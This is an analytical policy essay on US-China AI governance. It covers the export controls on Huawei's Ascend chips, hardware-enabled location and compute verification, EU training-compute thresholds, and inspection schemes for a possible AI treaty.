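The United States and China held their first official talks on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The agreement remains narrow and doesn't include common tests or an exchange of results.

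US-China talks on AI became more prominent again in 2026, and by July a new dialogue was in preparation. Li (2026), in *US-China AI rivalry, part 2*, saw this more as a sign that the rivalry was changing than that tensions were easing, because both governments were tightening control over their most advanced AI. Beijing was considering controls on model weights, training data and chip designs. If it restricted exports of weights, foreign laboratories would lose their easiest way of testing Chinese models.

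President Trump and President Xi were expected to discuss AI safety when they met in the United States in late September. The US rule on rented chips led to a new dispute in November.

A deal to slow the most advanced AI would be much harder to reach than an exchange of test results. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China won't accept a pace that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the US should use the threat of throttling to get a deal that binds both sides. A freeze at today's levels would lock in the American lead of eight months. Shared testing would require less of China. CAISI and the British institute already test models together, and the Chinese association could run the same prompts on Ascend chips, which American laboratories can't easily use.

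## Oversight that works through the chip

A government can try to oversee AI by monitoring data, code or chips. Data and code are easy to copy and hide, while a large cluster of AI chips is expensive, draws megawatts of power and depends on parts from very few companies. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, add that most of these companies, such as TSMC, Nvidia and ASML, are in the United States or allied countries. Huawei's Ascend chips depend much less on companies in those countries, since Huawei and its main manufacturer, SMIC, are both Chinese.

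### Export licences

To get an export licence, a company tells the government what chips it wants to ship, to whom and for what purpose. Officials approve the sale, refuse it or attach conditions. The chipmaker must know its customers and keep records, but it doesn't have to change the chip. Buyers have a reason to respect the conditions because they will want more chips later.

The US has no such power over a chip that Huawei sells to a company in China. It can limit how many Ascend chips Huawei makes by restricting supplies such as ASML's machines and Korean memory, but it can't use those restrictions to find out what the chips are running.

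### The US warning about Ascend chips

In May 2025 the US tried to reach finished Ascend chips wherever they were. BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) relies on a rule against buying, using, financing or servicing an item while knowing that someone has broken US export rules in connection with it. The argument runs as follows:

1. Advanced Chinese chips are probably subject to US export rules, because their designers used American software or their manufacturers used equipment based on American technology.
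2. Someone therefore probably needed a US licence to send the design to the factory, and another to send the finished chips back.
3. Unless BIS granted those licences, the production of the chip probably broke the rules.
4. Anyone who knows this and uses the chip may be breaking them too.

Publishing the argument strengthened its last step, because a company that has read the warning can hardly say it didn't know.

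The guidance names the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D but covers any Chinese chip above the US performance threshold. The 950DT has a total processing performance of about 8,000, above the main threshold of 4,800. Penalties include fines and imprisonment. In *U.S. Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Export Control Rule*, Crowell & Moring interprets the guidance as also binding people outside the United States and says that the usual licence exceptions don't apply.

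BIS promised not to take enforcement action against anyone who obtains a chip solely to analyse its technical capabilities. This would protect a laboratory that takes apart an Ascend chip, but probably not one that uses a rack of Ascend chips to test a model's safety.

BIS first said that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" violates US export controls, as Bloomberg Law's *US Warns That Using Huawei AI Chip ‘Anywhere’ Breaks Its Rules* (2025) reported. BIS soon removed that phrase, and the guidance says only that use "risks violating" the controls. The weaker wording fits the legal argument better, since most of its steps rest on probability.

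China called the guidance "unilateral bullying", according to Export Compliance Daily's *China Urges BIS to Rescind Guidance Outlining Restrictions on Huawei Ascend Chips* (2025). China's commerce ministry then warned that anyone who helped carry out the US measure might be breaking Chinese law, so a company with business in both countries could face penalties whether or not it followed the guidance.

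The guidance did not stop Chinese developers from using Ascend chips, and they have used many more since. It may have had more effect abroad. Malaysia withdrew the announcement of its first Ascend project about a week after the guidance, but no public evidence shows that the guidance was the reason.

### Ascend chips offered abroad

Huawei has since made at least one detailed foreign offer. *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters* (Stan, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Huawei bid to supply 2,008 Ascend chips for government data centres in Egypt, and the US State Department began assembling a rival offer from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft. According to *Egypt, the Newest Front in the US-China AI Race* (Adeli, 2026), Huawei proposed 1,408 950-series chips for training and 600 more, either 950s or older 910Bs, for two inference clusters, all within twelve months.

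The Egyptian system would be small. If its training chips were 950DTs running at 30 percent utilisation, they would need almost nine months to repeat the pre-training of DeepSeek's V4-Pro. The sale would matter more as a precedent. According to Pixel Magazine's *Huawei disputa centros de dados de IA no Egipto e agita Washington* (2026), it would be the first confirmed export of Ascend chips for AI data centres, after more than a year of failed attempts in the Gulf and Southeast Asia.

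Egypt may have chosen the American offer. Lee (2026) wrote in mid-September that President Xi and Egypt's president had agreed to expand cooperation on AI, but the article's headline was *Xi Came to Cairo. The Big Tech Deal Went to Washington*. A few days later, The Straits Times still listed Egypt among the markets Huawei was exploring.

Malaysia is also considering Huawei chips again. Deccan Chronicle's *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning* (2026), a Bloomberg story, reported that the government was leaning towards Huawei for a 2 billion ringgit ($494 million) project to keep national data under its control. Telecompaper's *Malaysia considers using Huawei chips for USD 494 million national AI project* identifies the chip as the 910C and the project's manager as Telekom Malaysia, a state-linked carrier. On 8 September, Wang (2026) noted in *Malaysia weighs Huawei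 Ascend 910C for MYR2 billion sovereign AI cloud* that the government had not announced a supplier and that the number of chips was unclear. The US rule of November 2026, which makes American chips harder to import into Malaysia, could make the government either more or less likely to choose Huawei.

Huawei's plans are at an earlier stage in Latin America. Its regional cloud chief said in June that the company was considering deploying Ascend chips there (Patrick, 2026).

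### Checking where a chip is

Export licences don't show whether a chip stayed where the buyer said it would. O'Gara and colleagues describe a way to check over the internet:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret key in each chip that the owner can't read.
2. A server in a known place sends the chip a random number.
3. The chip signs the number with its key and returns it.
4. The server checks the signature and measures the delay.
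5. Several servers repeat the test and combine their results.

The delay before a chip replies limits how far away it can be, because no signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply after 2 milliseconds, the signal travelled at most 600 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 300 kilometres. A reply from a chip in Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres away, would take at least 17 milliseconds.

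A smuggler could delay the responses but not speed them up beyond this limit, so a regulator can treat unexplained slow responses as suspicious. Copying the key is the more serious attack, because a cheap device in Kuala Lumpur could then respond in place of a chip in Shenzhen. Data centres that keep their chips off the internet for security would need another method.

The US Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require similar checks. The draft allows facility inspections, company attestations or location signals from the chip, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling its requirements "potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia had told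 him privately that it could meet them. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) quotes him as saying Nvidia "never put anything in writing". The company didn't respond to questions about his account.

The bill was not yet law in early December, but its chances had improved. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December the chair of the Senate Banking Committee agreed to attach three chip-export bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The main one would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act is probably also among the three, since it was one of three candidates in November.

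Location checks would help the US find smuggled Nvidia chips, but they wouldn't help oversee Ascend chips in China, because those chips are where Huawei intends them to be. The checks could even increase demand for Ascend, since Beijing has already objected to possible tracking in Nvidia's H20. The same method would technically work on exported Ascend chips, but Huawei would install the keys, so anyone relying on the results would have to trust that it hadn't kept copies.

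### Signed reports from the chip

A location check doesn't show what a chip is running or for whom, but the chip itself could keep a record. O'Gara and colleagues describe a meter that counts clock cycles or another measure of work. A protected part of the chip signs the count with a secret key, and an inspector uses the matching public key to confirm which chip sent it.

Adding up such counts would show how much computing a training run used. Outsiders can only estimate this for Xing 4, but signed counts from all 8,192 chips would give the total, provided the inspector knew that no other chips were used. A developer could still try to hide a run by splitting it among several data centres or mixing in irrelevant calculations.

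More detailed reports could cover the model itself, but they require confidential computing, in which a chip works on encrypted data and models that even the machine's owner can't read. An inspector could then run a safety test without seeing the developer's weights or revealing the test questions to the developer. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024) describes Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, as the first GPUs with such a mode.

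Huawei has worked on this too. Researchers at its Zurich research centre and ETH Zurich built a prototype by changing the firmware, the built-in control software, of an Ascend 910A (Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, 2024, *ASCEND-CC*). At start-up, the chip checks that Huawei signed its firmware. It then receives the encrypted model and data, and blocks the host computer from the chip's memory before decrypting them. It also checks that nobody has altered the list of operations to run, and encrypts the results before releasing them.

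The protection slowed a very small language model by 0.91 percent and one with 8 billion parameters by 0.028 percent. Nvidia's version also relies on protected features in the server's main processor, while the prototype's security depends only on the accelerator, so an inspector would have fewer parts to examine in the prototype.

But the researchers designed the prototype to protect customers from a cloud company, and they assume the chip itself is trustworthy. In an inspection, the chip's owner may be trying to cheat, and it would have the machine in its own building and possibly Huawei's help. A valid signature would show that the report came from a particular chip, but not that Huawei's firmware had counted accurately. The prototype also ran only small models on single chips, not a training run on thousands.

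Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest that an inspector could take over firmware approval from a manufacturer it doesn't trust. Huawei would have to agree, and the inspector would need to check sample chips against their designs for hidden circuits. American chips aren't secure enough either. Baker and colleagues report that individual researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken leading companies' hardware protections.

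The same components could enforce rules as well as report on them. Under a proposal called offline licensing, a chip would need a signed digital licence for a set amount of computing, and would slow down or stop once it had used that amount. Each licence would carry the chip's identification number and its own serial number, so the owner couldn't move it to another chip or reuse it. Whoever issued the licences could disable a country's AI by refusing to renew them. China would therefore be very unlikely to let Washington issue them, and Malaysia or Egypt might not let Huawei do so.

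### Training-compute thresholds

Signed counts would be especially useful for laws that depend on how much computing was used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer then has to test the model for serious risks, reduce them and report serious incidents.

V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters and was pre-trained on 33 trillion tokens, which took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, 3 percent below the threshold. Even if DeepSeek rounded those figures down from 49.5 billion and 33.5 trillion, the total would be 9.95 × 10²⁴, still below the threshold.

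But the estimate leaves out post-training and the extra arithmetic for long texts. The European Commission's guidelines count both, along with the computing used to generate artificial training data. MiniMax used a fifth as much computing on reinforcement learning for M4 as on pre-training. DeepSeek would have needed only 4 percent as much to put V4-Pro over the threshold, so the model probably exceeds it.

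A developer can't avoid the rules just by keeping a model slightly below the threshold, because the Commission can also designate models on other grounds, including their size, benchmark results and how many businesses use them.

| Model | Estimated pre-training (operations) | Share of EU threshold | Chips used for pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xing4.1-Preview | 2.4 × 10²⁴, assuming 24 trillion tokens | 24% | Ascend 910C |
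| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 25% | Partly Ascend, according to Huawei |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 97% | Undisclosed, probably Nvidia |
| LongCat-2.0 | 1.01 × 10²⁵ | 101% | Chinese, type undisclosed |
| MiniMax M4 | 1.3 × 10²⁵, assuming 33 trillion tokens | 131% | Undisclosed |

All five are far below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in California's law. President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, used the same threshold.

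The EU threshold applies whichever chips a developer used, but the chips affect who can check the computing power it reports. A foreign data centre that rents out Nvidia chips has its own records of a training run, but for LongCat-2.0 only Meituan, its suppliers and perhaps the Chinese authorities have such records. The published weights don't show how many tokens a model was trained on, so a developer could report fewer. Regulators can test an open model's abilities themselves, so for these models benchmark results are a more reliable basis for designation than computing power.

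### Counting chips for a treaty

A treaty on AI would need stronger checks, because governments themselves might cheat. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes a system modelled partly on nuclear inspections:

1. At random moments, each chip's firmware copies the part of the model in its memory and stores a fingerprint of it, a short code that matches only that copy.
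2. The developer keeps a record of every training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random, check them for tampering and read the fingerprints.
4. The developer shows which training run produced each fingerprint. On a computer that both sides trust, the inspectors repeat short pieces of the run to test the record.
5. An international directory follows every chip from the factory to its owner, so that nobody can build up a secret stock.

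Inspectors would need to examine surprisingly few chips. Suppose a developer has 100,000 H100s and secretly does 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations more than the treaty allows, about as many as V4-Pro's pre-training. Even at full speed, that takes about 3,800 chips for 30 days, or 3.8 percent of the total. If chips store a fingerprint every ten days on average, each has a 95 percent chance of storing at least one in that time. A single random inspection therefore finds evidence with a probability of about 3.6 percent. For a 90 percent chance of catching the developer, the number of inspections *n* must satisfy

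$$1 - (1 - 0.036)^n \geq 0.9$$

which gives about 63 a month. Shavit calculates 771 a year and assumes that one inspector could check at least 1,000. Covering 10 million faster chips worldwide would take about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

The calculation fails if the directory is incomplete, because inspectors can't sample chips they don't know about. This is a large problem for Huawei's chips, because outside estimates of its 2025 output differ by 600,000. At 30 percent utilisation, about 17,000 Ascend 910Cs could repeat V4-Pro's pre-training in a month, so a secret stock equal to just 3 percent of that difference would be enough. TSMC also made about 2 million dies for an intermediary, which shows that large quantities can reach the wrong owner before anyone notices.

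Huawei also writes the firmware that would store the fingerprints. Shavit warns that a chipmaker and a developer could work together to disable the logging, and recommends that chipmakers use openly published designs for the security circuits. The method also needs more technical work, because researchers have already found ways to fake the training records that earlier versions relied on.

### Checks that don't rely on the chip

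Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, only one of which depends on features inside the AI chips. A second would use network taps to record samples of the data that chips exchange, and a third would use sensors to measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, national intelligence and interviews with staff.

These layers suit Ascend clusters better than reports from the chips because inspectors could attach taps and sensors to existing machines. In China Telecom's training method, for instance, supernodes regularly send each other corrections to the model. A tap on the links between supernodes could reveal a training run if the traffic wasn't encrypted. The links inside a supernode are part of Huawei's own hardware, so a complete tap would probably require Huawei to redesign that hardware.

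Power meters are less precise. Inspectors would estimate how much electricity the declared work should need and look for use above that amount. A small secret run could fall within the margin of error, so Baker and colleagues recommend this approach only where a small amount of undeclared computing is acceptable.

Inspectors would also want to repeat parts of a declared training run. If the run used Ascend chips, a repeat on Nvidia hardware wouldn't match exactly, because different chips round numbers differently. If the inspectors used their own Ascend chips, hidden functions in those chips could distort the results, and American inspectors would need permission from BIS to use them. Baker and colleagues propose converting the code to run on trusted hardware and checking that the results are close. Simulating the foreign chip is also possible, but one expert told them it would take about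 10,000 times as much computing.

Personnel-based checks could start soonest because they need no new technology. Large AI projects involve many people: GPT-4 had 287 listed contributors, not counting Microsoft's staff. These checks weaken if a government can limit a secret project to a small, closely watched group. Baker and colleagues expect the technical layers to remain open to evasion until researchers make substantial progress.

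### Could Chinese chips make verification easier?

The Institute for Progress estimates that nearly half of Chinese AI companies' computing power may come from rented or smuggled Nvidia chips. Nobody has a complete list of those chips. If Chinese developers used almost only Chinese chips, nearly all of their hardware would come from a few factories under one government. Beijing could order every chipmaker to build the same logging into its chips and give inspectors the production records. It would also have less reason to fear American backdoors.

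This is a serious argument, since Shavit's system depends on having few factories to watch. But it works only under demanding conditions:

- **Both governments want the treaty.** The United States would have to accept similar inspections of Nvidia's chips and American data centres.
- **Foreign chips become rare in China, or inspectors count them too.** Otherwise a developer could declare its Ascend chips and train in secret on smuggled ones.
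- **Inspectors can watch production.** They would need access to SMIC's factories and to the plants that join dies and memory. This would reveal Huawei's output and yields, which the US could use to design better export controls, so Beijing would probably want those controls relaxed first.
- **Owners declare the chips they already have.** Inspectors would have to check these declarations without a full record of past production.
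- **Huawei opens its designs.** Foreign engineers would need to examine them, compare them with randomly chosen chips and share control over the firmware.

Central control can also hinder inspectors, because a government with the power to make every chipmaker cooperate can order a chipmaker, a data centre and their staff to hide a violation together. Even with full access to the factories, the United States would want taps, power meters and its own intelligence to detect a secret training run that Beijing had approved.
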